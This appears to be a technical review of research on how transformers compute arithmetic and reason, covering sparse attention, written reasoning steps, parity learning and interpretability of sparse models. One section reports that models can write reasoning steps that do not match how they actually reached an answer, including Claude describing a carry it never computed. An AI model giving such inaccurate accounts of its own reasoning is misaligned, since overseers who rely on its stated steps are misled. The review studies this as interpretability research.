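A model can also learn a procedure and later rely on it less. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model on written solutions worked from left to right. The model first learned to follow the steps and later began to retrieve some intermediate results directly. It solved over 80% of new problems, so memorized results and a general procedure can be useful together.

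### Beyond the trained size

A set of heuristics could in principle be correct for an entire domain. Only about 500,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers have a sum below 1,000. If a model's heuristics gave the right answer for every pair, no test within that range could distinguish it from a model that uses the school method. The difference might appear with longer numbers, which take up several tokens and require the model to carry from one token to the next.

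Tokenization may also affect which method a model learns. Nikankin and colleagues point out that the method taught in school works on one digit at a time, while the models they studied combine several digits in one token. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) describes a small model trained specifically on five-digit addition. The model answers accurately, and researchers could identify the algorithms it uses. So the fact that general language models use heuristics doesn't mean transformers can't learn a systematic method.

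A model that learns such a method for one size won't necessarily succeed on larger ones, as Saparov and colleagues' search models showed. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) describes a network that does extend its procedure to larger sizes. Wei disputes the view that multiplication is hard because distant digits affect each other, and argues that this depends on how a model receives and processes the numbers.

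Wei writes two binary numbers along the sides of a grid and fills each cell with the product of its two digits. Multiplication then requires only moving values diagonally and passing carries to the next row. A network with 321 parameters learned these local rules from numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When applied repeatedly, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests, using about one step per bit.

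Transformers trained on the same grids predicted individual steps perfectly but failed completely when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. Wei attributes this failure to softmax, which distributes attention differently when the number of positions changes. The effect resembles the loss of sharpness that Veličković and colleagues found on long lists. A deeper transformer would not necessarily solve the problem, because these models could already run for as many steps as they needed.

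The comparison favours Wei's network because it can read only neighbouring cells, which is what this task requires. Wei's transformers had the same training examples, which give the correct next state at every step. The grid also supplies all the products of digit pairs, so none of these networks had to learn which digits to combine. Bai and colleagues' transformer had to learn this through attention, and did so only with worked steps or an extra training target.

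## Reasoning in written steps

If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it names the capital, every later pass can read "Texas" as an ordinary token from the first layer onwards, so the second lookup doesn't have to start partway up the network, after the first has finished. A calculation with fifty dependent steps then needs many short passes instead of a very deep model. In each pass, some heads find the latest result, others find the next part of the question, and the model writes one more token.

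A written token enters at the first layer, so writing a step lets a model reuse its early layers, much as a looped model does, but the result has to fit into words. Any other information the model computed at the position of "Texas" is available only to layers after the one that computed it.

### Parity with and without steps

Parity is a simple task that shows how much written steps help. The model reads a string of bits and has to say whether the number of 1s at certain positions is odd (1) or even (0). The positions stay the same throughout training, but the model isn't told what they are. Suppose the string is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and the positions are 1, 2 and 4. The bits there are 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is 0.

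Without steps, a training example contains only the string and the answer. With steps, it also contains the running result.

| Token written | How it follows | What the model has to read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first bit is 0 | Position 1 |
| 1 | The result so far is 0 and the second bit is 1 | The last written token and position 2 |
| 0 | The result so far is 1 and the fourth bit is 1 | The last written token and position 4 |

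Without written steps, no single secret bit helps predict the answer. If the first of three secret bits is 0, the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and learning the second bit doesn't change that. Attending to a secret position therefore doesn't improve the model's predictions until the model uses all three. There are 4,060 possible sets of three positions among 30 bits, and about 5 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 among 100. With written steps, the previous result and one secret bit determine each new token, so attending to that bit improves predictions immediately.

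Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, compared small GPT-2-style transformers trained with and without written steps. They generated new 30-bit strings throughout training and counted how many a model needed before it scored 100% on a separate test. As they increased the secret positions from one to four, this count grew exponentially without steps and far more slowly with them. On 100-bit strings, a model with one layer and one head learned from written steps even when all 100 positions affected the answer. Without steps, 10 million strings were not enough to learn the task with four secret positions.

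Wen and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer with the right weights can compute parity without written steps. The difficulty is learning those weights. When the number of parameters is limited and training goes through the data a fixed number of times, learning k secret positions without steps takes at least about 2^(ck) examples, for some positive constant c. The proof treats the weights as a memory. Each example gives very little information about the positions, and a memory smaller than about nk bits, where n is the string length, can't hold enough examples to identify them. With steps, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to n, apart from logarithmic factors.

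The proof also shows how sparse attention forms when the examples include steps. Attention starts out uniform, but the MLP can already detect a weak correlation between the next token and the one bit that determines it. Training therefore raises the attention weight on that bit until it receives nearly all of the weight. The MLP then learns to combine the bit with the previous result. Zucchet and colleagues described the same mutual reinforcement, and written steps supply the initial correlation it needs.

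Sparse attention can also form without steps if a model sees the same data many times. Wen and colleagues trained models to compute the parity of six secret positions in 20-bit strings, using 10,000 strings, about 1% of those possible. Most of the models trained without steps were perfect on new strings after up to 1,000 passes through the data, whereas five passes were enough with steps. In a successful run without steps, attention gradually sharpened while accuracy stayed flat, and accuracy jumped once all the heads were sharp. Wen and colleagues conclude that sparse attention is crucial for learning parity. However, finding a few positions is the whole task here, so a successful model would probably attend to them whether sparsity helped it learn or resulted from learning.

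The researchers also looked for the effect in ordinary maths problems. Qwen2-7B had sharper attention on worked solutions than on bare answers. This comparison is biased towards worked solutions, because the measure takes each head's sharpest attention at any token, and longer texts have more tokens. A version of the model with further training on maths had even sharper attention on the same worked solutions, a difference that text length can't explain.

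### What steps make possible in principle

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers can compute with different numbers of written steps. The main results for an input of n tokens are as follows.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to n | Everything that takes linear time, and nothing that needs more than quadratic time |
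| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

The proofs use repeated lookups to make a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols. The transformer has no tape, so its written tokens record what the machine wrote and how it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, the transformer adds up the movements to get the machine's position, finds the last step at which the machine was in that position, and reads the symbol the machine wrote then. A few attention patterns, applied repeatedly, are therefore enough to run any program.

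The number of steps matters a great deal. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) points out that, under standard assumptions, a logarithmic number is still too few to decide whether a path connects two nodes in a graph with one-way links. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) also reports experiments in which transformers without written steps needed great depth for serial tasks or failed at them. The table's two middle rows assume an idealized form of attention that averages over the highest-scoring positions, which real softmax only approximates. Nobody has proved that fixed-depth circuits are weaker than polynomial-time computation, though most researchers believe it.

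These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio et al., 2024) proposes globality as a measure of how hard a task is to learn. A task's globality is the smallest number of input tokens that a model must consider together to do noticeably better than chance, given that it already knows how often each token occurs. The parity of three bits at secret positions in a long string has a globality of 3, because any two of those bits reveal nothing about the answer.

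Abbe and colleagues' main example is a graph that forms either one loop of 2n nodes or two separate loops of n nodes. The task is to determine whether two nodes are connected. Any n − 1 links look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least n. A GPT-2-style model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task at n = 7 within 100,000 training steps, and the training needed also rose steeply with n for models of up to 85 million parameters. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can make efficient progress on a task only if its globality stays constant as the input grows. They prove that training fails on a variant of the loop task, whose globality grows with the input.

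Written steps can lower the globality to 2 for parity and to 3 for the loop task, where the steps trace a walk from node to node. But Abbe and colleagues prove that the barrier remains in their variant if training rewards only the final answer and the model must find the steps itself. Their theorem applies to models with random initial weights. A language model is trained on many worked solutions before its answers are rewarded, so the steps it is likely to write already include useful ones.

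### Heads that appear in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained further to write long chains of thought. Developers use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked solutions, which is called distillation when a stronger model wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training favours those that earn a reward, usually for a correct answer.

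In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) searched for attention heads that such training brings into use. They ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based search described earlier, on models before and after training, each time contrasting the opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the opening of a base model's answer, such as "To determine the". They counted a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. The openings differ in tone as well as in what they lead to, so this method could also pick out heads that maintain a conversational style.

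Park and colleagues tested whether the new heads matter by setting the outputs of about five to ten of them to zero. The table shows the percentage of problems that two distilled Qwen models solved. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Test | 1.5B model, intact | 1.5B model, new heads removed | 7B model, intact | 7B model, new heads removed |
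|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 40.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 46.6 |
| AMC | 66.2 | 59.0 | 81.9 | 78.3 |
| GPQA | 18.6 | 17.1 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Removing the heads hurt the smaller model on every test, but the larger model improved on three of the four. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gain from 40.0 to 53.3 is four problems and the loss from 30.0 to 26.6 is one. In the smaller model, removing heads that the researchers had identified using trivia questions reduced all four scores to zero, so even a drop to zero doesn't show that a head specializes in reasoning. This weakens another of their results, in which removing about ten new heads from a fine-tuned model lowered scores sharply, often to near zero.

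Fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked solutions added many attention heads to its circuit, about half of them within the first 100 training steps, and most of them stayed. Under GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and few remained at the end. The difference between the two methods was less clear in a small Llama model, where reinforcement learning eventually added many heads too.

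Park and colleagues also studied Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. They found no heads that belonged only to the circuit for its thinking mode, so written reasoning in this model seems to rely on heads that it also uses when it answers directly. Turning thinking mode off brought more heads into the circuit, and removing some of these extra heads improved the direct answers on four of five tests.

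In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a reasoning model's ability its base model already has. They used each reasoning model's internal activity to group the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's residual stream, makes it write that kind of sentence. They then let the base model solve problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Where the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to add.

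With four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid closed about 76% of the gap in maths scores between the base model and the reasoning model. It needed a vector at only about 5–12% of tokens. With four distilled models, it closed about 8% of the gap on average, and none of it in the smallest. Choosing the kind of sentence at random cut the recovery to 20–28% in the two reinforcement-learning pairs the researchers tested, and replacing the trained vectors with random ones made the base model worse.

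Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. This fits the smaller and less stable changes that Park and colleagues saw in Qwen under reinforcement learning. But the hybrid still depends on the reasoning model for the hardest part, which is choosing what to do next at each disagreement. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean that they failed to find the right vectors.

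### Masking earlier steps

A chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, but the answer may depend on only a few of its sentences. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) looks for such sentences in 20 solutions, averaging 144 sentences each, by a distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Researchers first interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer. By this measure, calculations changed the answer most. They then restarted the solution 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the restarts in which the model replaced the sentence with something different. By this measure, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered most. The results differ because the model will often redo a missing calculation a few lines later if its plan calls for it, while a different plan leads to different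 calculations.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first pursued the answer 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. A sentence that makes the model check the first digit therefore helps more than further multiplication would.

Some attention heads, which Bogdan and colleagues call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences, mainly plans, doubts and checks. Removing these heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. To find out which sentences depend on which, the researchers blocked all later attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer and head, and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. The results correlated only modestly with those from restarting the solution (0.20 on average,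 or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures direct effects, while restarting also captures indirect ones.

A necessary reasoning step can look irrelevant if its information reaches the answer indirectly. *CRISP* (2026) reports that a model writing its final answer attends mostly to the marker that ends its reasoning, which has already gathered information from earlier steps. Deleting the steps that received strong attention from this marker made the model much less certain of the answer, while deleting the others had little effect. Researchers who blocked only the answer's attention to an early step could therefore miss that step's importance, because the marker would still pass on its information.

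*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) shows such a route more clearly, in a model whose intermediate steps are internal vectors instead of words. When the researchers blocked the answer position from attending to all six steps and the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. Restoring access to only the second step brought it back to 97%, while restoring access to only the end marker brought it to just 4%. The last input reached the answer by a separate, direct route, so even a model built to work in steps may use them for only part of a problem.

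In September 2026, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues used masking to study how a model begins a step (*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*). They sorted the steps in maths solutions into eight operations, including recalling a formula, making a deduction and doing arithmetic. For each operation, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes it from the others. The same word had different internal representations depending on the operation it belonged to, and the directions identified operations better than the wording alone did.

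Jeong and colleagues then kept the text fixed and blocked the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it. For every type of operation, this reduced activity along the corresponding direction. The model therefore uses recent text to represent what kind of step it is starting. The experiment measured this internal signal, not the final answer, so it doesn't show which steps the answer depends on.

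### When the answer does not come from the written step

A model can write a correct step and reach its answer by another route. Claude, for example, said it had used a carry to add 36 and 59, but its internal pathway never computed one. *MicroLens* (2026) describes another example, in a small Gemma model told to think step by step. The answer, "Canberra", was already readable at the question mark from layer 25 of 34, before the model had written any reasoning or mentioned Australia. The written steps may therefore not have been necessary, although a model doesn't always use an answer that is readable inside it, as the unused bridge entities in Wang and colleagues' transformers showed.

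Reasoning steps can also come too late to affect the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked the probability of the answer after each step in several families of reasoning models. It often settled abruptly at a single step well before the end. Stopping at that step shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. The earlier steps did change the answer, so this is evidence only against the importance of the later ones.

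The amount of attention a model pays to a step is not enough to show whether its answer depends on that step. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compared attention to real steps with attention to shuffled ones. Qwen3-8B's attention differed between the two even on tasks where its answer did not depend on the steps. Qwen3-0.6B's attention barely differed, yet the model often needed its steps to solve maths problems.

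Interventions can separate the two possibilities. Suppose a model has written "Dallas is in Texas" and is about to name the capital.

| Intervention | Expected if the model uses the written step | Expected if it works from the question |
|---|---|---|
| Block later attention to "Texas" | The answer becomes unreliable | Little changes |
| Block later attention to "Dallas" | Little changes | The answer becomes unreliable |
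| Replace "Texas" with "California" | "Sacramento" | "Austin" |

The table holds only if no other token has already picked up the same information. If both routes are active, as they were inside Claude for this question, blocking just one may change little, so researchers would have to block both together.

Replacing a step can also fail to show whether the model relied on it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly copies the answer stated in it, wherever that answer appears. If a chain ends with "so the answer is Austin", changing an earlier step to "California" may have no effect, even if the model used that step when it wrote the chain. A fair test would remove the stated answer before changing the step, or let the model rewrite everything after the change.

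*State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes reasoning tokens from their meaning in English. When training rewards only the final answer, the tokens can help the model reach it without describing the computation. A model could therefore depend heavily on a written step for information that a reader wouldn't find in it. Masking the step would reveal this dependence, but researchers would need to change the step's wording and its internal vectors separately to learn which the model uses.

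### The template objection

Even if a model does use its written steps, they may not amount to general reasoning. A model that has read many worked solutions could have learned which kind of line usually follows which, and could be filling in the new numbers. Its chain of thought would then be repeated pattern matching. Parity fits this description because each step combines the result so far with the next bit, which gives only four cases, and all four appear constantly in training. Writing out the steps makes parity learnable by breaking it into these cases, so the model doesn't have to go beyond what training covered.

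Some evidence suggests that models learn the form of a step separately from its content. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* cites earlier findings that worked examples can help a model even when their steps are wrong. In Jeong and colleagues' experiments, the internal signal for an operation was almost as clear when the model performed the operation incorrectly as when it performed it correctly.

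But familiar steps can combine into an unfamiliar computation. A processor runs every program using a small set of instructions, and the proofs about Turing machines rely on the same fact. The objection is stronger if it concerns how a model chooses and repeats its steps, because a template could fail there even when each step is easy.

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested whether small transformers can join steps they had seen only separately. Letters stood for quantities connected by fixed rules, such as B = A + 1 and C = B + 2. The training data contained only fragments of each chain, mixed with irrelevant letters. In the test, the model had to write out a complete chain, such as A = 105, B = 106, C = 108.

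Without examples in the prompt, the models almost never produced the letters in the right order, although they calculated nearly every value correctly when given the steps before it. When the prompt included a complete chain with different numbers, accuracy rose sharply. A three-layer model wrote 99.6% of five-letter chains correctly after training on fragments of up to three letters. Yin and Wang traced this to two attention mechanisms. Induction heads copy the order of the letters from the example, and the second mechanism finds the value needed for the next calculation and ignores the rest.

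They argue that the models learned a general program, since the same two operations work for fragments and for complete chains. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can run this program. This is a good reply to the claim that transformers can only repeat whole solutions from training. But every rule was familiar and the prompt supplied the order, so the models did not have to plan. Accuracy was also poor when the training fragments were shorter than about 0.3 of the full chain. If a model had fully learned to find the previous value and apply the rule, its accuracy should not depend on that ratio.

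Abbe and colleagues found a similar weakness in the loop task. They trained a model to write out 6-step walks and tested it on 12-step walks in graphs with the same number of nodes. The model failed on the longer walks, even though each step still consisted of finding the next link. Wei's transformers had the same trouble with repeated multiplication steps.

Abbe and colleagues then restricted the model's attention so that it could read only the question and the latest step while writing the next one. They also renumbered the positions so that each step looked like the first. The model now succeeded on the longer walks. With the same method, models trained on parity problems of up to 30 bits could solve problems with 50 to 55 bits, and models trained to add 10-digit numbers could add 18-digit ones. Hiding the older steps stopped the model from tying its procedure to the length of the chains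 in training. However, the researchers had to decide what each step should contain and which tokens to hide, which they could do because they already knew the algorithm.

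## Whether sparsity itself helps

When Abbe and colleagues hid the older steps of a chain of thought, their models could follow longer chains than those in training, though renumbering the positions may also have contributed. Few other experiments show that limiting which positions a model can attend to extends a procedure to new lengths. Most of the other evidence only shows that sparsity and a successful procedure occur together. An induction head, for example, attends to one position because copying requires only one, so its sharp attention may be a result of learning to copy rather than the reason the model learned to. To separate cause from effect, researchers have to vary a model's sparsity while keeping everything else the same.

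### Why reading few inputs might help

Goyal and Bengio, in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, argue that sparse selection suits the kind of knowledge people can put into words. The statement that a dropped ball will fall involves few things, yet it is a strong prediction. By contrast, it is very hard to find a rule that predicts one pixel of an image from three others. They therefore want models to represent the world as many small rules, each connecting a few high-level variables, and to apply the same rule to different objects. Attention could supply each rule with its arguments. The query would describe the kind of object the rule needs, and the rule would be applied to whichever object has a matching key.

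If the world has this structure, reading few inputs should help with systematic generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A rule that reads two tokens from a vocabulary of 50 has 2,500 possible inputs, and the training data can easily include them all. A rule that reads ten tokens has about 10¹⁷, so nearly every input it receives will be new.

Li (2022), in *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization*, points out a gap in this argument. Attention makes the routes through a model sparse for each input, but Goyal and Bengio's small rules describe a fixed structure in which each variable depends on only a few others, whatever the input. A model can have sparse routes without having learned that structure. For example, a head could attend to a single name in every sentence but choose the name using the topic, the punctuation and the sentence length. The answer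 would then depend on almost everything in the text, even though each attention pattern would have only one strong edge.

Li also gives a reason why attention may help anyway. A component that receives only part of the input is more likely to receive something that appeared in training. If a head picks out one familiar word, later layers can process it correctly even if the whole sentence is new. Ignoring irrelevant words in this way lets a model treat a new sentence like an old one. That makes better use of the training data's coverage, but it does not take the model beyond pattern matching.

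### How many examples a head needs

The theoretical case for sparse selection is clearest for learning from limited data. In *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021) proved that a head can learn a function of a few tokens from a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the context length T. The result requires the head's weights to stay below a fixed size or grow very slowly with T.

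The proof counts how many noticeably different functions such a head can represent. The fewer there are, the less likely it is that one of them fits the training data by luck. With m training examples, the gap between training error and test error is at most about

√(c log(mT) / m)

where c depends on the size of the weights and further logarithmic factors are left out. One might expect a stronger dependence on T, because a small change in the head's matrices changes all T scores and the effects could add up. But softmax weights always sum to one, so the effect on the output is at most proportional to the largest change in any single score. The count therefore only has to keep the largest error small, and the cost of doing so for T tokens grows with log T.

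Edelman and colleagues also showed how an attention head and an MLP can represent any function of s bits. The head spreads its attention evenly over the s relevant positions, and the MLP acts as a lookup table, storing an answer for each of up to 2^s combinations of values. The theorem explains how a model can find the relevant tokens efficiently, but the computation it then performs on them need not be general.

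In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer transformers to predict a label for strings of T bits. The label was 1 only if three particular bits were all 1, and the models weren't told which three. The number of examples needed grew roughly with the logarithm of T, and about 70 were enough for 300 bits. With 300 bits there are about 4.5 million possible sets of three, and each label gives at most one bit of information about which set is right, so no learner could reliably identify the set from fewer than 23 examples. A model trained on 50 examples fit them perfectly but failed on new strings. In a successful model, attention to the irrelevant bits fell almost to zero.

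These results show that heads can learn sparse functions from few examples, but not that heads are biased toward them. A head whose queries and keys are zero averages over every token and still meets the same size limit. The theorem also covers only the number of examples needed, not training time. For parity, a few examples can be enough in principle to identify the secret positions, but Wen and colleagues' experiments showed that finding them by training can take a very long time.

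### Selecting by content or by position

Ram, Clarkson and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus*, tested the effect of sparsity more directly. They trained small transformers on eight tasks with 5,000 examples each, using the same settings for every kind of attention. Some models could attend to every position, and others only to a fixed pattern of positions, such as a window around each token. A third group used top-k attention, in which each head attends only to its k highest-scoring positions. In the main comparison, k was 5.

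Top-k attention learned the training data faster than full attention on every task except one, which all the models learned almost immediately. On ListOps, which requires evaluating nested list operations, it reached 95% training accuracy after 121 passes through the data, compared with 167 for full attention. On Even Pairs, it needed 6 passes instead of 53. Fixed patterns gave no consistent benefit. On some tasks, models with fixed patterns could not fit the training data until the researchers added a global token that every position could read.

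Ram and colleagues attribute the difference to the range of the scores that enter the softmax. Their bound on how much a small change can affect the output is worse when the scores are widely spread, which also weakens the guarantees for training. If a query's scores are 6, 5, 5, 1 and −4, their range is 10, but the top three have a range of only 1. A fixed window could include both the 6 and the −4, so it may not reduce the range at all. Measurements confirmed that top-k models had a smaller range. This explanation concerns how smoothly training proceeds, and it doesn't depend on the task having a sparse structure.

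The effect on generalization was much smaller. On four of the eight tasks, including parity and modular arithmetic, every kind of attention stayed near chance on new examples, even though the full-attention models had fit all the training data. Top-k attention had better final accuracy only on ListOps, where it peaked at 36.3%, compared with 35.1% for full attention. Accuracies were similar on the other three tasks. The new examples were also the same lengths as the training examples. The experiment is good evidence that selecting by content can speed up learning, but it gives little reason to think sparsity produces a general procedure where full attention does not.

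A different design did much better on combinations of rules not seen in training. *In-Context Compositional Learning via Sparse Coding Transformer* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles that require inferring a rule from completed examples and applying it to an unfinished one. After 40 million training tasks, the paper's four-layer model solved 76.3% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with 58.1% for a standard transformer.

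The design replaces softmax with a function that sets small scores to zero, but it also adds the attention patterns of the completed examples to the pattern of the unfinished one. In a simplified one-layer version, the unfinished example starts blank, so all its scores are zero. A standard head then gives everything equal weight, which explains the standard model's blurry pictures. Setting small scores to zero would not solve this by itself, because the output would be zero. In that version, the transferred patterns must supply the rule, although sparsity may keep irrelevant content out of the answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from sparsity.

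### A gate on every attention edge

Researchers can also take a finished model and train it further to use fewer connections. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a gate on every attention edge. The gate from position j to position i opens with probability σ(q(i) · k(j)), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If G(i, j) is 1 for an open gate and 0 for a closed one, the head computes

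r(i) = Σ G(i, j) A(i, j) v(j)

A closed gate removes an edge completely, whereas penalizing the softmax weights would only shrink them.

The training objective is to minimize the expected number of open gates while keeping the next-token loss at or below a target τ. In practice, training adjusts the model to reduce

expected open gates + λ(loss − τ)

and adjusts λ at the same time. When the loss is above the target, λ rises and accurate prediction counts for more. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and closing gates counts for more. The model therefore keeps losing edges until its predictions would get noticeably worse.

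| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.24 |
| Loss after | 3.501 | 2.287 |
| Attention edges still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

On a 64-token text, each GPT-2 head keeps fewer than ten edges on average. Perplexity, a common measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token, rose by about 2% for GPT-2 and 5% for OLMo. The sparse OLMo model largely kept the original model's scores on a selection of its benchmarks. Draye and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring dense or long-range attention need more study. A text of 512 tokens is also much shorter than many chains of thought.

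Many of the lost edges probably did little. Kervadec and colleagues had found that small traces could recover the top prediction in ordinary models. The gates also let a head write nothing at a position, so the head no longer needs an attention sink.

To see whether circuits became smaller, Draye and colleagues had the original GPT-2 and a sparse version copy the last letter of a repeated string. Explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version. Most of those 9 clearly attended a fixed distance back, to where the string had occurred before. On other tasks, including the Mary-and-John task and completing a date range with a later year, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

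Those figures come from ranking the components separately for each prompt. When the researchers ranked them by average importance over many prompts, the sparse GPT-2 needed more heads than the original on the date task. They suggest that it uses different circuits for different dates. If so, this is an example of the gap Li described, because the model has become sparser on each input without finding a smaller structure that works for all of them. A general procedure for comparing years would probably use mostly the same heads for all years.

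### Easier to read, but possibly a different mechanism

Draye and colleagues illustrate the benefit for interpretation with two small models that add two-digit numbers. Each has four layers with one head per layer, and both gave the right sums in the examples shown. In the ordinary model, information about each digit spreads over all the positions, and the attention maps show no obvious method. The sparse model had a penalty on attention edges throughout training. In its first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the two digits to be added, and in the next layer it attends to the carry if there is one.

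The sparse model's attention looks much more like the method taught in school, which makes it easier to understand. But this resemblance doesn't show that the model generalizes better, and the examples don't include longer numbers, which could test that. The resemblance also doesn't show that the ordinary model uses the same method in a less visible way, since the two models were trained separately.

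The same problem affects GPT-2 and OLMo, even though their sparse versions started from the original weights. GPT-2 trained for another 1.2 million steps, which could change all its weights. In OLMo, training changed the MLPs as well as the attention heads. The objective rewards any rearrangement that preserves predictions with fewer edges, so a model could merge the work of several heads, move work into an MLP, or drop a backup route. Draye and colleagues describe the model as reorganizing its connectivity. They found that training the sparse model to match the original's output probabilities helped, but the sparse model could match them using different internal steps.

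The reduction from 61 heads to 9 shows that GPT-2's architecture can support a much smaller copying circuit at nearly the same loss, but not that 52 of the original heads were irrelevant to how the original model copied. To establish that the two models use the same mechanism, researchers could translate an internal value from one model into the other and check whether the answer changes as expected.

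### Sparse weights and sparse neurons

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried a form of this translation in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Weight sparsity differs from sparse attention because the missing connections are between units inside the model and stay missing for every input.

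The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks. Circuits in a weight-sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. One complete circuit, which decides whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. But the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. For a fixed number of total weights, making a model sparser makes its predictions worse.

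Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate internal values between the two, to relate these circuits to the ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's unit for quotation marks and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. This is preliminary evidence that the two models represent some of the same things, and it is more direct than comparing the sizes of their circuits.

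Another circuit from this study is the clearest example of a sparse, readable mechanism that is not general. It determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. The numbers below are invented for illustration and use a threshold of 0.15.

| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
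|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One, correct |
| Nested | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two, correct |
| Long and nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One, wrong |
| Flat, after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two, wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit and then confirmed them in the complete model. The model measures depth by the density of brackets, so its answer depends on the length of the list, which a person counting brackets would ignore. Sparse weights also don't imply sparse attention, since the head that does the counting in this circuit attends evenly to everything.

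*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) introduced a test model whose neurons are sparse but whose attention is unrestricted. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at each token position. The five-layer model was trained on short children's stories. Descriptions of its neurons predicted when they would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. A circuit of 11 neurons was enough to recover 95% of the model's confidence in "eat" as the ending of "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". In 15 further examples, the median circuit had 12 neurons.

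The drawback of this kind of sparsity may be modest. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions of their model and fitted a formula to the losses. According to the formula, reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. They designed the model to check interpretability methods against known units, not to test reasoning. A circuit that links hunger and searching to "eat" may well be an association learned from many similar stories, and its small size and readable neurons would be just as useful if so.

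### Top-k attention in deployed models

Developers of large models use sparse attention mainly to save computation. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) traces its spread since September 2025, when DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) in V3.2-Exp. In DSA, a small indexer scores all earlier tokens for each query, and the main attention heads read only the highest-scoring ones, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. DeepSeek has kept this approach through V4.1. Open models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Alibaba and Tencent also use versions of this top-k selection, as has Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro since October 2026.

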